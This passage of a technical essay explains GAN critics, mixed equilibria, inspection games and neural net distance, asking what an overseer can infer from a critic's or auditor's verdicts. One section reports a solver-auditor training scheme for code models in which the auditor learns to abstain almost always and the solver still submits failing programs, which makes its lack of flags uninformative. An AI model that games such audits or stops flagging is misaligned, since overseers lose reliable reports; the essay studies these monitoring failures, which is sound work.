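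They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, disabled two of its legs, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. With the state-only reward, the robot learned a new gait and scored 130, compared with 315 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy from Ho and Ermon's method, transferred directly to the damaged robot, scored −59 and didn't move forward. On standard tasks where nothing changed, the two methods performed about equally well, so the informative critic didn't improve the generator's imitation, but it did retain a reward that could be used to train a new policy.

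The construction predates GANs. Noise-contrastive estimation, from 2010, trains a classifier to distinguish real data from a fixed source of noise. The classifier outputs p_m/(p_m + p_noise), where p_m is its internal model of the data. Nowozin and colleagues describe the method as a GAN with a fixed generator, in which the discriminator learns the data distribution.

*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) describes a variant in which an overseer who saw only the classifier's outputs couldn't tell whether p_m, the model inside it, was untrained or perfect. Before every training step, the program copies p_m and uses the copy as the noise source. The two terms in the formula are then equal, so the classifier outputs one half for every sample throughout training. p_m still improves because the copy stays fixed during each step, so a change to p_m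 would change the output. Goodfellow proved that the expected gradient is exactly half that of maximum likelihood, the standard method of adjusting a model to make the observed data as probable as possible.

*The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) questions the assumption that noise indistinguishable from the data is best for training the inner model. It also finds that the best proportion of noise is generally not 50%.

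### When the premises fail

The flatness argument assumes that the generator's only reward comes from the critic and that the generator can move probability freely between outputs. Under these assumptions, the critic's scores are equal across everything the generator produces. If the generator can also match the target, the scores are equal across the real data as well. If any of these assumptions fails, the critic can retain information, and what it retains depends on which assumption failed.

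Language-model training usually breaks the premise that all reward comes through the critic. As *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains, developers typically subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy, partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in a learned reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term that favours outputs the reference finds likely. With a penalty of weight τ as K, Dai and colleagues' formula makes the critic's score

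τ log [p_data(x) / p_ref(x)]

plus a constant. The critic then retains a record of how the target differs from the reference. If the reference produced 70% sharp, 20% slightly blurred and 10% badly blurred photographs, the scores would be −0.34τ, 0.41τ and 0.69τ. As the penalty gets weaker, the critic gets flatter.

If training adds a separate reward for correct answers, the critic's scores at rest must offset that reward, because all the answers the generator still produces must earn the same total. For example, if a verifier adds 1 for each correct answer, the critic must score the wrong answers among them exactly 1 higher than the correct ones. Fanconi and colleagues describe existing methods that add a verifier's reward to a critic's in this way. Training rarely reaches exact rest, but an overseer shouldn't assume that such a critic's high scores indicate correct answers.

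Multiplying the two rewards, as Damani and colleagues did for program repair, gives a different result. A program that fails its tests gets zero reward whatever the discriminator outputs, so the indifference condition makes the scores equal only among programs that pass. Damani and colleagues also trained the discriminator only on model outputs that had passed, so neither its training nor the generator's incentives determine how it scores a failing program.

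A real network can't move probability freely between outputs, because changing one weight changes the probabilities of many outputs at once. Suppose a generator can adjust only its share of sharp photographs, and the rest always divide 60 to 40 between slightly and badly blurred. A critic could score slightly blurred photographs 0, sharp ones 0.4 and badly blurred ones 1. The blurred photographs average 0.4, the same as the sharp ones, so the generator is at rest even though the scores are far from flat. The critic keeps whatever differences in score the generator can't act on. Nagarajan and Kolter's stability proof rules this out by assuming, in effect, that the generator is flexible enough to respond to any critic that isn't flat.

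Tasks with many steps restrict the generator in another way, since a policy can't reach a state without passing through the states that lead to it. Ho and Ermon write this as a set of equations that the policy's visits to each state must satisfy. A critic could award a point for entering a room and deduct it for leaving, and every route that ended outside would have the same total. The scores would vary from step to step, but they wouldn't show which route was better.

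Trial-and-error training also depends on which outputs the generator tries. Although in theory an output outside the support can't score higher than those inside it, in practice a critic might give a very high score to an output the generator has never produced. The generator would then stay at rest until it produced that output by chance.

The critic may look flat on everything the generator produces even if the generator can't match the target. For example, a generator that can't make badly blurred photographs does best by producing 62.5% sharp and 37.5% slightly blurred ones, which matches the ratio of sharp to slightly blurred photographs in the collection. The ideal discriminator then outputs 0.44 for both kinds and 1 for any badly blurred photograph. An overseer who looked only at generated photographs would see a constant score, even though the discriminator could identify a fifth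 of the real collection as real with certainty.

Fanconi and colleagues' critic of reasoning doesn't have to go flat, because its negative examples include expert solutions with planted errors, which remain however good the generator gets. On grade-school mathematics, a critic trained only to separate expert from model solutions ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 62% of the time. Labelling by answer raised this to 77%, and the full set of planted errors raised it to 85%. The critics were also useful after training. Choosing the solution that the critic scored highest out of 16 samples, rather than one at random, improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, subject and training method, by up to 17.4 percentage points.

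## What randomised verdicts and inspections reveal

The generator that couldn't make badly blurred photographs still reached an equilibrium, because it could divide its output freely between the two kinds it could make. Many networks can't do this, and the game may then have no pure equilibrium, meaning that for every fixed choice of generator and critic, at least one could do better by changing. The two networks then either keep changing or randomise. Either way, a single verdict from the critic can look confident but depend mostly on chance or timing.

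### Games with no resting point

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example on a circle. The real data are three evenly spaced points, each with probability one third. The generator places all of its output at a single angle, which it can adjust. The critic's output is a narrow bump, 1 at the centre and close to zero elsewhere, and the critic can adjust only the bump's position. As in a Wasserstein GAN, the critic's payoff is its average output on real data minus its average output on generated data.

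The critic's best response is to put the bump on a real point that the generator isn't producing, for a payoff of about 1/3. The generator's best response is then to move to the centre of the bump, which cuts the critic's payoff to about −2/3. The critic moves the bump to another real point, and this cycle repeats forever. Freezing the critic partway through would leave it scoring two of the three real points near zero.

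Larger networks don't necessarily solve the problem. In a second example, the generator controls three points and the critic averages three bumps. This game does have an equilibrium, with one generated point and one bump on each real point. But if the three generated points start together and the players take turns replying optimally, the points stay together and jump from one real point to another forever. So cycling during training doesn't prove that the game has no equilibrium.

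Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved that an unrestricted generator facing any fixed, continuous critic can do no better than always produce a single output with the highest score.

A GAN can lack an equilibrium even when the data are simple. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved this for data that follow a bell curve. Suppose the real data have a standard deviation of 2, and a limit on the generator's weights keeps its standard deviation at 1 or below. Its closest match is a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. Against that generator, the ideal discriminator outputs about 0.33 at the centre and 0.69 two units away, because the generator produces too few samples far from the centre. The generator then gains by shifting all its output to one side, and the discriminator then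 lowers its scores there. The proof covers the original GAN, many other f-divergence GANs and some versions of the Wasserstein GAN.

The result depends on how the generator fails to match the data. If its distribution is always too wide rather than too narrow, the Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium, because the critic gives its highest scores near the centre and the generator's output is already as close to the centre as it can be.

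Farnia and Ozdaglar also ran six experiments, training three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator updates each. Then they froze the critic and trained the generator alone for another 10,000 updates. At an equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen. In all six experiments it fell rapidly from the start, and the pictures lost their quality completely. Training therefore hadn't stopped at an equilibrium, though the games may still have had one. The critic's scores for the generated pictures rose as the pictures got worse, which shows that a score can mean little once the critic stops adapting.

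### A toy GAN that has to randomise

The smallest GAN with no pure equilibrium has two possible outputs, A and B. The real data are A or B with equal probability. The generator can make only A or only B, and the critic must label one of them fake, giving it 0 and the other 1. The critic's payoff is again its average output on real data minus its average on generated data. The first average is always one half, so the payoffs to the critic are:

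| | Generator makes only A | Generator makes only B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic labels A fake | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Critic labels B fake | −1/2 | +1/2 |

This is matching pennies with stakes of 1/2. Whichever options the two players choose, one of them would rather switch. If the critic labels A fake with probability q, its average payoff is q − 1/2 against a generator that makes A and 1/2 − q against one that makes B. The generator would pick whichever is lower, so the most the critic can guarantee is zero, which it does by setting q to 1/2. By the same reasoning, the generator makes A and B with equal probability.

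At this equilibrium every verdict is fully confident, either 0 or 1, but the verdicts for each output average one half. If the sample is A, the critic rejects it half the time whether it is real or generated, so the verdict carries no information about where the sample came from. In the ideal GAN, an overseer can see the critic's uncertainty because it outputs 0.5, but here a single verdict doesn't show that the critic chose it by coin toss.

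Asking the critic again may not reveal that its verdict came from a coin toss. If the critic tossed once and kept the result, it will reject A every time, and a hundred identical rejections contain no more information than the first. Trained networks resemble this kind of critic because training ends with one set of weights, so the same input usually gets the same score.

How often the generator tosses its coin also matters. A single generated sample is A or B with equal probability, exactly like a real one. But if the generator tosses once for a whole batch of ten, the batch is all A half the time, compared with one time in 1,024 for independent real samples. A batch of ten As is therefore 512 times as likely under the generator as under the data, so an overseer could learn a lot from the batch that the critic's verdict on one sample could never contain.

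The critic randomises in this game only because it has to label something fake. If it could output one half for both A and B, it would guarantee itself a payoff of zero without randomising. The generator would still have to randomise, because otherwise the critic would go back to labelling the generator's one output fake.

Arora and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 extends this arrangement, a mixture of generators facing a constant critic, to neural networks. It describes an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing. The generator's side picks at random, with equal probability, from

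T = CΔ²p log(LL′L_φ p/ε) / ε²

generator networks, and the critic outputs one half for everything. Here p is the number of adjustable weights in the critic, Δ limits the size of the payoffs, the three L terms limit how sharply the networks and the payoff can respond to small changes, and C is a constant. Halving ε therefore takes a little over four times as many generators.

The generator can't gain by changing, because the critic gives every output the same score. On the critic's side, the theorem assumes that for any single output, some generator can come arbitrarily close to producing it every time. An infinite mixture of such generators could reproduce the real data. Arora and colleagues drew T generators at random from that mixture and showed that, if T is large enough, every critic with p weights gets nearly the same average from the sample as from the full mixture. The guarantee doesn't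 extend to larger critics.

They also showed how to combine the mixture into a single network with one more layer, in which an extra random input switches on one of the smaller generators at a time. Together with the constant critic, that network forms an approximate pure equilibrium. The random choice between generators becomes part of the noise that a GAN's generator already uses, but the size of the combined generator grows roughly with p². In a more modest experiment, they trained five generators against five discriminators on CIFAR-10 and reached an Inception score of 7.72, compared with 7.34 for a single GAN about five times the usual size.

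### The inspection game

Critics can also randomise whether they look at all. In an inspection game, one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other, the inspector, chooses whether to check. Suppose the first player gains 2 from a violation if the inspector doesn't check and loses 6 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 for each inspection and gains 5 for each catch. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the inspector's.

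| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −6, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game isn't strictly zero-sum. For example, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 without raising the potential violator's. But the indifference condition doesn't require a zero-sum game, so it still determines both probabilities. Let v be the probability of a violation and i the probability of an inspection. The inspector is indifferent when 5v − 1 = 0, so violations occur 20% of the time. The potential violator is indifferent when 2(1 − i) − 6i = 0, so inspections occur 25% of the time.

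Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. Raising the penalty for a violation from 6 to 14 halves the inspection rate and doesn't change the violation rate.

| | Violations | Inspections | Violations that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Penalty of 14 instead of 6 | 20% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Catch worth 10 instead of 5 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |

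With the higher penalty, more violations go unnoticed than before. Making catches more valuable to the inspector, or inspections cheaper, does reduce violations.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved the general version of this result for a game between the police and the public. When fines rise, drivers slow down at first. But police who find fewer speeding drivers patrol less, and drivers speed up again until speeding returns to its old equilibrium rate. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating the police as a fixed risk the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who assumed he was alone on his island. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support for his result, since poor data would lead to the same finding.

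Weissing and Ostrom (1991) objected in *Crime and Punishment* that the result holds only in some games, depending on how a player is linked to the others, including those in a similar position. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that laboratory studies found that higher penalties do reduce inspection, but that offenders also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

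Another objection is that the players may never reach the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, modelled citizens and inspectors who copy the more successful members of their own group. In infinitely large groups, the rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium forever. The average crime rate over a full cycle equals the equilibrium rate, so the penalty still has no effect on that average.

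In finite groups, chance eventually eliminates one strategy or another. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each setting. Crime usually died out when the penalty was very high, because the cycle passed so close to zero crime, and also when the penalty barely exceeded the gain. It survived most often at intermediate penalties. When inspectors were extremely rare, the penalty again stopped mattering, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start.

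These results restore a role for penalties, but they rely on the strong assumption that people can only copy a strategy somebody still uses. Under that assumption, crime never returns once it has disappeared. An AI model that samples its outputs at random could produce an old violation again, so the disappearance of violations would be less permanent in AI training.

### The choice to inspect and the finding

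In the inspection game, the inspector's coin toss doesn't depend on the case, so with the original payoffs 20% of inspected cases are violations, the same share as among all cases. Learning that an inspector has chosen a particular case should therefore not change anyone's estimate of whether it is a violation.

An inspection's finding does carry information. If inspections are accurate, one that finds a violation raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 100%, and one that finds nothing lowers it to zero. The toy GAN has no equivalent step. Its critic's verdict is a coin toss, and nobody checks whether it is correct.

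An overseer who can't tell a clean inspection from no inspection learns little from the absence of a reported violation. Under the original payoffs, a case with no reported violation still has a 15.8% chance of containing one (0.15 out of 0.95), only a little below the 20% for all cases. Raising the penalty to 14 increases that chance to 17.9%, because fewer cases are inspected.

An inspection can also be valuable to someone else when the inspector is indifferent to making it. The inspector gains nothing on average from checking one more case, because the expected value of a catch equals the cost. Suppose an overseer would lose 100 from each violation that escapes, and a catch prevents that loss. For the overseer, one more inspection is worth 20 on average and costs 1. The equilibrium rate of inspection reflects the inspector's rewards, and nothing in the game adjusts it to the overseer's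 needs.

### A bluff that carries information

A randomised action can also contain real information while leaving the opponent no better off. In a standard poker example, a player holds a strong or a weak hand with equal probability and may bet the size of the pot. The opponent can then fold, or call the bet and see the hand. If the opponent calls, a strong hand wins and a weak one loses. The player bets every strong hand and half of the weak ones.

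Out of every four hands, then, the player bets two strong ones and one weak one. A bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 1/2 to 2/3. If the pot is 1, the opponent who calls risks 1 to win 2, and the average result is

(1/3 × 2) − (2/3 × 1) = 0

which is also the result of folding. The opponent has learned something true about the hand and still can't gain by acting on it. The player chose the rate of bluffing to produce exactly this outcome. For the player to be indifferent about bluffing, the opponent must call half the time, so that a bluff wins 1 as often as it loses 1.

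On average, seeing whether the player bets removes about 31% of the uncertainty about the hand, partly because a player who doesn't bet certainly has a weak one. A bystander with other stakes could use this information. Suppose the bystander can make an even-money side bet that the hand is strong. Made before the player acts, the side bet breaks even on average. Made after the player bets, it wins two times in three and gains a third of the stake on average.

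"No information" is therefore too strong a description of some mixed equilibria. Nobody can learn from the toy GAN's verdict where a sample came from, because the verdict has the same probability for real and generated samples. The poker bet, however, is useless only for the opponent's choice between calling and folding. An overseer isn't a player in the training game, so they may still learn something from an equilibrium that leaves the generator or the critic indifferent.

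### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues applied the inspection game to language models. In their model, a solver answers a prompt, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a costly check. At the mixed equilibrium, the probability of a good answer and the probability of an audit are

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

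Here r_catch is the auditor's reward for a catch, r_audit is the penalty for any audit, and r_fp is the extra penalty for auditing a good answer. Ω is what the solver gains from a bad answer, and r_A − r_M is what it loses if an audit exposes one. With the payoffs of the earlier example, p_align is 4/5 and p_audit is 2/8, which match the 80% compliance and 25% inspection found there. The formula also shows that a larger penalty for false alarms leads to fewer good answers. Raising r_fp by 3 would lower their share from 80% to 50%.

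Gradient training doesn't reliably settle at a mixed equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed changing the rewards during training. They tested the idea on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming. One copy, the solver, wrote a Python program or abstained. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote one test that a faulty program should fail or abstained. The system then ran the auditor's test and a trusted set of tests to check whether the auditor had found a real bug.

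A controller chose among eight reward tables. In each of 80 rounds, the system trained the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75. The controller scored the resulting pair according to the researchers' own priorities: 1 for a correct program without a false alarm, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. It then favoured the tables that had recently led to good scores, while still trying the others.

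Agarwal and colleagues call a submitted program that fails the trusted tests a hallucination. On held-out problems, the hallucination rate of the controller's solver fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6%. Three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards and one that trained only a solver, all ended near 60%, and the controller's final rate was 52% below the best of them. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest tasks, the rate was 56.75%, about 32% lower than the 84% for one of the fixed-reward runs.

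Much of the gain came from abstaining. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the original model's hallucination rate. It chose its abstentions well, since its forced answers to the problems it would have skipped failed 99% of the time. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward solver and scored below the original model on the researchers' own scale. The researchers trained each method only once.

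Whether the auditor kept auditing depended on the rewards. The default table gave it 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm, −2 for an invalid test and 0.05 for abstaining on a correct program. In a run that used this table throughout, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. It stayed active under a simpler table that gave 1 for a catch and 1 for a test that a correct program passed, with no penalties and no reward for abstaining.

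Agarwal and colleagues use the logic of the inspection game to explain the collapse, arguing that auditing was no longer worthwhile once correct programs became common. That can't be the whole explanation, because nearly 60% of the solver's held-out samples were still hallucinations at the end of the run, and an accurate inspector facing so many violations would check every program. The penalties for false alarms and invalid tests may simply have made abstaining safer for an auditor that wrote poor tests. Whatever the cause, the auditor abstained on good and bad programs alike, so an overseer could learn almost nothing from an abstention.

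The controller's run kept a working auditor, but the solver seems to have contributed more of the improvement. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different rounds, later solvers generally did better with every auditor, while auditors stopped improving after round 22. The final solver scored 0.286 with the round-22 auditor and 0.213 with the final auditor, though each pairing had only 400 samples.

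Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but haven't yet tested, a safeguard against an auditor that stops flagging. A judge, such as a human or a more reliable evaluator, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model knows in advance which unflagged answers the judge will see. A flag can carry information about the case, because the auditor reads the answer before deciding whether to flag it. Being picked for random review carries no such information, so the answers picked fairly represent everything the auditor let through.

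Suppose the auditor flags none of 1,000 answers and the judge reviews 50 of them at random. If 10 of those 50 are wrong, the best estimate is that 200 of the 1,000 are wrong, with a standard error of about 60. The overseer still doesn't know which of the unreviewed answers are wrong, but now knows not to treat the lack of flags as evidence that they are right.

Review at that rate wouldn't necessarily deter the solver. With the payoffs of the inspection game, a violation with a 5% chance of review still earns 1.6 on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 38 to make that average negative. Raising the penalty does help deter violations here, because the review rate is fixed in advance and doesn't fall when violations become rare.

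## What a win by the generator certifies, and for which critics

When a generator wins, its critic can do no better than guess. If the game really is near an equilibrium, no other critic that training could have produced would do much better. In that case, the generator's outputs resemble the reference, the collection of examples the critic compares them with, as far as any of those critics can detect. Unlike a judge's review of a random sample of answers, a win does not measure how often the outputs are wrong. How useful the resemblance is depends on the critic class and on what the reference contains.

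### Neural net distance

Arora and colleagues turned this resemblance into a number. Let F be the critic class, and let each critic D in it output a number between 0 and 1. The distance between two distributions μ and ν is the largest gap that any critic in the class achieves between its average outputs on them:

d_F(μ, ν) = max over D in F of |E[D(x)] over μ − E[D(x)] over ν|

This is the total variation distance if F contains every function with outputs between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance if F contains every 1-Lipschitz function. Arora and colleagues call it the neural net distance when F consists of neural networks with p adjustable weights. For the original GAN's logarithmic rewards, they use a similar formula that subtracts the payoff for always outputting one half, so that guessing scores zero.

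A generator wins with margin ε if its distance from the reference is at most ε. With a margin of 0.1, a critic that answers only "real" or "fake" is right at most 55% of the time on an even mix of real and generated samples.

The margin also limits how common a flaw can be. Suppose some critic in the class flags flawed outputs with probability w (its power) and sound ones with probability f (its false-alarm rate), and that both rates are the same for reference and generated outputs. If the flaw occurs in a share r_ref of the reference and r_gen of the generated outputs, the critic's two averages differ by (w − f)(r_gen − r_ref). This can't exceed ε, so

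r_gen ≤ r_ref + ε/(w − f)

If a flaw occurs in 2% of reference outputs and the critic has a power of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a margin of 0.01 limits the flaw to 4% of generated outputs, and a margin of 0.1 limits it to 22%. If no critic in the class flags flawed outputs more often than sound ones, there is no limit. Even with a perfect detector, a flaw that occurs once in a million reference outputs could occur once in a hundred generated ones without exceeding a margin of 0.01.

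### Why the standard distances mislead on samples

Training uses only samples from the two distributions. Arora and colleagues say that a distance generalises if its value on the samples is close to its value on the full distributions. Their Lemma 1 shows that the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance can take very different values on the samples than on the full distributions.

In their example, the data follow a bell curve in a large number of dimensions d, scaled so that a typical point lies about 1 from the centre. They draw m points at random, where m grows no faster than a fixed power of d, and treat the sample as a distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between this sample and the distribution it came from is log 2, the maximum, because a continuous distribution gives any finite set of points a probability of zero. The Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1, because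 a new point almost certainly lies at least 1.2 from every point in the sample. A generator that always produced the centre point would be only about 1 away, so by the Wasserstein distance it would be a better copy of the data than the large sample is.

When measured from samples, these distances can therefore be too large or too small. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the true distance is zero, but a sample from the generator and a sample from the data are still more than 1.1 apart. If the generator has memorised the training examples, its samples nearly coincide with the training set, but its true distance from the data is more than 1.1. Adding a little noise to the samples still leaves the Jensen-Shannon divergence within 1/m of its maximum.

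Neural net distance does generalise. Arora and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 requires the number of examples from each distribution to be at least

m = c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

As in the formula for mixtures of generators, Δ bounds the size of the payoffs, the L terms bound how sharply the critic and the payoffs respond to small changes, and c is a constant. With this many examples, the distance between the samples is within ε of the true distance with probability at least 1 − e^(−p).

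The proof works by counting critics. In a simplified version, each of a critic's p weights is stored in 16 bits, so the class contains at most 2^(16p) critics. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one) limits the chance of an error above ε to at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). The sum of these chances over the class falls below 1 once m exceeds about 5.5p/ε², and a slightly larger m makes it negligible. Arora and colleagues allow weights of any precision, so they count critics on a fine grid of weights and use the limits on sharpness to extend the result to critics between grid points. The same real examples can be used throughout training, because the count covers every critic in the class and changing the generator doesn't change the real examples.

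This requirement is hard to meet. CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity faces, has about 200,000 photographs. By the simplified count, that is enough for a margin of 0.1 only if the critic has fewer than about 360 weights. The count covers the worst case, so larger critics may generalise well in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### What a small critic misses

The count also implies that a generator can win merely by picking pictures from a fixed list of m genuine photographs. If m is above 5.5p/ε² and the list is random, every critic in the class almost certainly gives the list nearly the same average score as the full distribution. The generator then wins with margin ε, although its support contains only m pictures. Arora and colleagues state in Corollary 3.2 that a critic with p weights can't distinguish a distribution from one supported on roughly p/ε² points, ignoring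 logarithmic factors.

For a critic with a million 16-bit weights and a margin of 0.1, a list of about 550 million photographs is enough for the generator to win. CelebA's annotators describe each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes. If every combination could occur, there would be about 1.1 trillion (2^40), and the list could include at most 0.05% of them. Halving the margin makes the necessary list four times as long.

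Giving the critic more real photographs doesn't solve this. The critic's average over the full distribution could be estimated more precisely, but for every setting of the weights that average is already within ε of the average over the list. To do better, the critic would need to recognise which photographs are on the list, and a million weights can't store enough information about 550 million pictures. Comparing the generator's pictures with the training set may not expose the problem either, because the list need not contain any training examples.

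A small neural net distance can mean that the generator is good or, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, that the critic class is too weak to detect the difference. One way to investigate is to look for repeats among many outputs, since a generator with a limited list of outputs eventually repeats itself.

### The birthday-paradox test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses repeated images to estimate how many distinct pictures a trained GAN could produce. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. For the same reason, a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

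They generated a batch of s pictures, had a program select the 20 most similar pairs, and looked for near-duplicates among them by eye. They repeated this with new batches. If at least half of the batches contained a duplicate, they estimated the support at about s². (That is a round figure. With equally likely outputs, an even chance of a duplicate in a batch of 400 implies about 115,000 outputs, compared with an s² of 160,000.)

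| Generator | Pictures | Batch size with duplicates at least half the time | Estimated support (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early image GAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of three | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, a GAN with an added encoder | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 |

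The first two estimates are smaller than the CelebA training set, but the GANs hadn't simply memorised it, because the training pictures closest to the duplicates looked different from them. Arora and Zhang also ran what they called a crude first test, training DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, as the theory suggests, and then levelled off.

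The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the method requires someone to decide which pictures count as the same, because exact duplicates can't occur in a continuous distribution. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) explains that human inspection prevents false matches. The program could still miss true matches, which would make the generator appear more varied than it is, so Arora and Zhang treated their estimates as upper limits.

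The review also notes that the birthday calculation assumes equally likely outputs. If a generator made one picture 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, a batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time, even though the generator's support was huge. Arora and Zhang replied that such unevenness would be a failure of training. Their test was inconclusive on pictures of bedrooms. The closest pairs shared a noise pattern that appeared in 43 of 900 samples, and the pairs without it didn't look alike.

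Thanh-Tung and colleagues read the results more favourably, as a sign that GANs generalise to some extent, because a generator can produce several times more distinct pictures than its training set contains. The later face generator in *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) had an estimated support of about 60,000 faces, three times its training set of 20,000. That estimate relied on a face-recognition network instead of human inspection, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. These figures describe only the GANs of that period, but the method is still useful because a batch can reveal a lack of variety that no single picture shows.

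### Larger critics and better-matched critics

A bigger critic can detect a longer list, but it may also memorise which training examples are real. Thanh-Tung and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can memorise them if its number of weights is proportional to the number of samples times the number of values in each. They estimated that real data sets would require between a few million and hundreds of millions of weights, comparable to the discriminators then in use. Such a critic pulls the generator towards particular training pictures instead of the distribution they came from. In their experiment with two bell curves, a larger training set didn't solve the problem, but penalising steep slopes between real and generated samples improved the critic.

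Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, proposed designing the critic for a specific kind of generator, so that it has to detect only the failures that generator could produce. For example, if all the distributions are bell curves, critics with a single artificial neuron are enough. Up to constant factors, the distance they define is at least the Wasserstein distance divided by √d and by a factor for how stretched the curves are.

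For generators that are invertible neural networks, Bai and colleagues designed critics with one extra layer and proved that, up to factors that depend on the networks,

W² ≤ d_F ≤ W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the generator's distribution and the data, in the regime where W is small. A small d_F then guarantees a small W, so the generator can't have dropped most kinds of picture. This is consistent with Corollary 3.2 because an invertible network with continuous noise can't produce only a finite list. The main guarantees assume that some generator of the same kind could match the data exactly, and Bai and colleagues tested them only on artificial data. They suspect that poor optimisation, rather than a shortage of data, explains much of the missing variety in practice.

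If the generator is unrestricted, even very large critics may fail to detect that its output is far from the target distribution. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) base their argument on pseudorandom generators, functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose such a function turns 100 random bits into 200. It can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, and nearly all of the others differ from every output in more than 20 places, so its output is far from uniform, but no efficient critic can detect the difference.

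Chen and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks and a broad family of continuous distributions. They assumed, as many cryptographers believe, that local pseudorandom generators exist, meaning ones in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. If so, some generators with a fixed number of layers stay a constant Wasserstein distance from the data and still fool every critic whose size, depth and slope grow only polynomially. This holds even when another generator could match the data perfectly. The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training would ever find a generator that fools these critics while staying far from the data.

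Chen and colleagues also showed that proving a generator has won would be hard. For generators that stretch their random input enough, an unconditional proof that they fool shallow critics only slightly larger than the output would separate the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹, a breakthrough in complexity theory. Evidence of a win therefore usually consists of failed attempts to find a better critic.

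### When fooling every test is the goal

In cryptography and complexity theory, a generator succeeds if it fools every test in a class. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test separates them, and for many purposes one can then replace the other. Similarly, suppose a generator fools every critic in a class. If a critic in that class can compute some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the blur of a photograph on a suitable scale, the quantity's average over the generated outputs is within ε of its average over the reference. Someone who needs only such averages can use generated data in place of real data, even if the Wasserstein distance between them is large.

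Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that any distribution with high enough min-entropy, however complex, can be simulated efficiently. Min-entropy is high when no single outcome is very probable. For tests of a given size, they constructed a simulator that is only moderately larger than the tests, has the same min-entropy as the original distribution and fools every test. The short list of Corollary 3.2 has too little min-entropy to qualify. They also noted, eight years before Arora and colleagues, that a modest number of random samples would be enough to fool the tests if the simulator didn't need high min-entropy.

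One of their proofs uses a zero-sum game between simulators and tests. By the minimax theorem, either some mixture of simulators fools every test, or some mixture of tests catches every simulator. They showed that no such mixture of tests exists, so some mixture of simulators must fool every test.

Their more general theorem covers functions as well as distributions. A simulator of a function can fool every test in the class while giving wrong answers on many inputs, as long as no test can tell the inputs where its answers are too high from those where they are too low. Trevisan and colleagues also gave evidence that a simulator for tests of a fixed size has to be about as large as the tests. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) avoids this limit by letting the test size depend on the function. It shows that every function has a simulator of some size s that fools tests of size up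 to s^100 with a margin of 0.1. The upper limit on s is the input length raised to the power 10^300, so the result matters for theory rather than for practical models.

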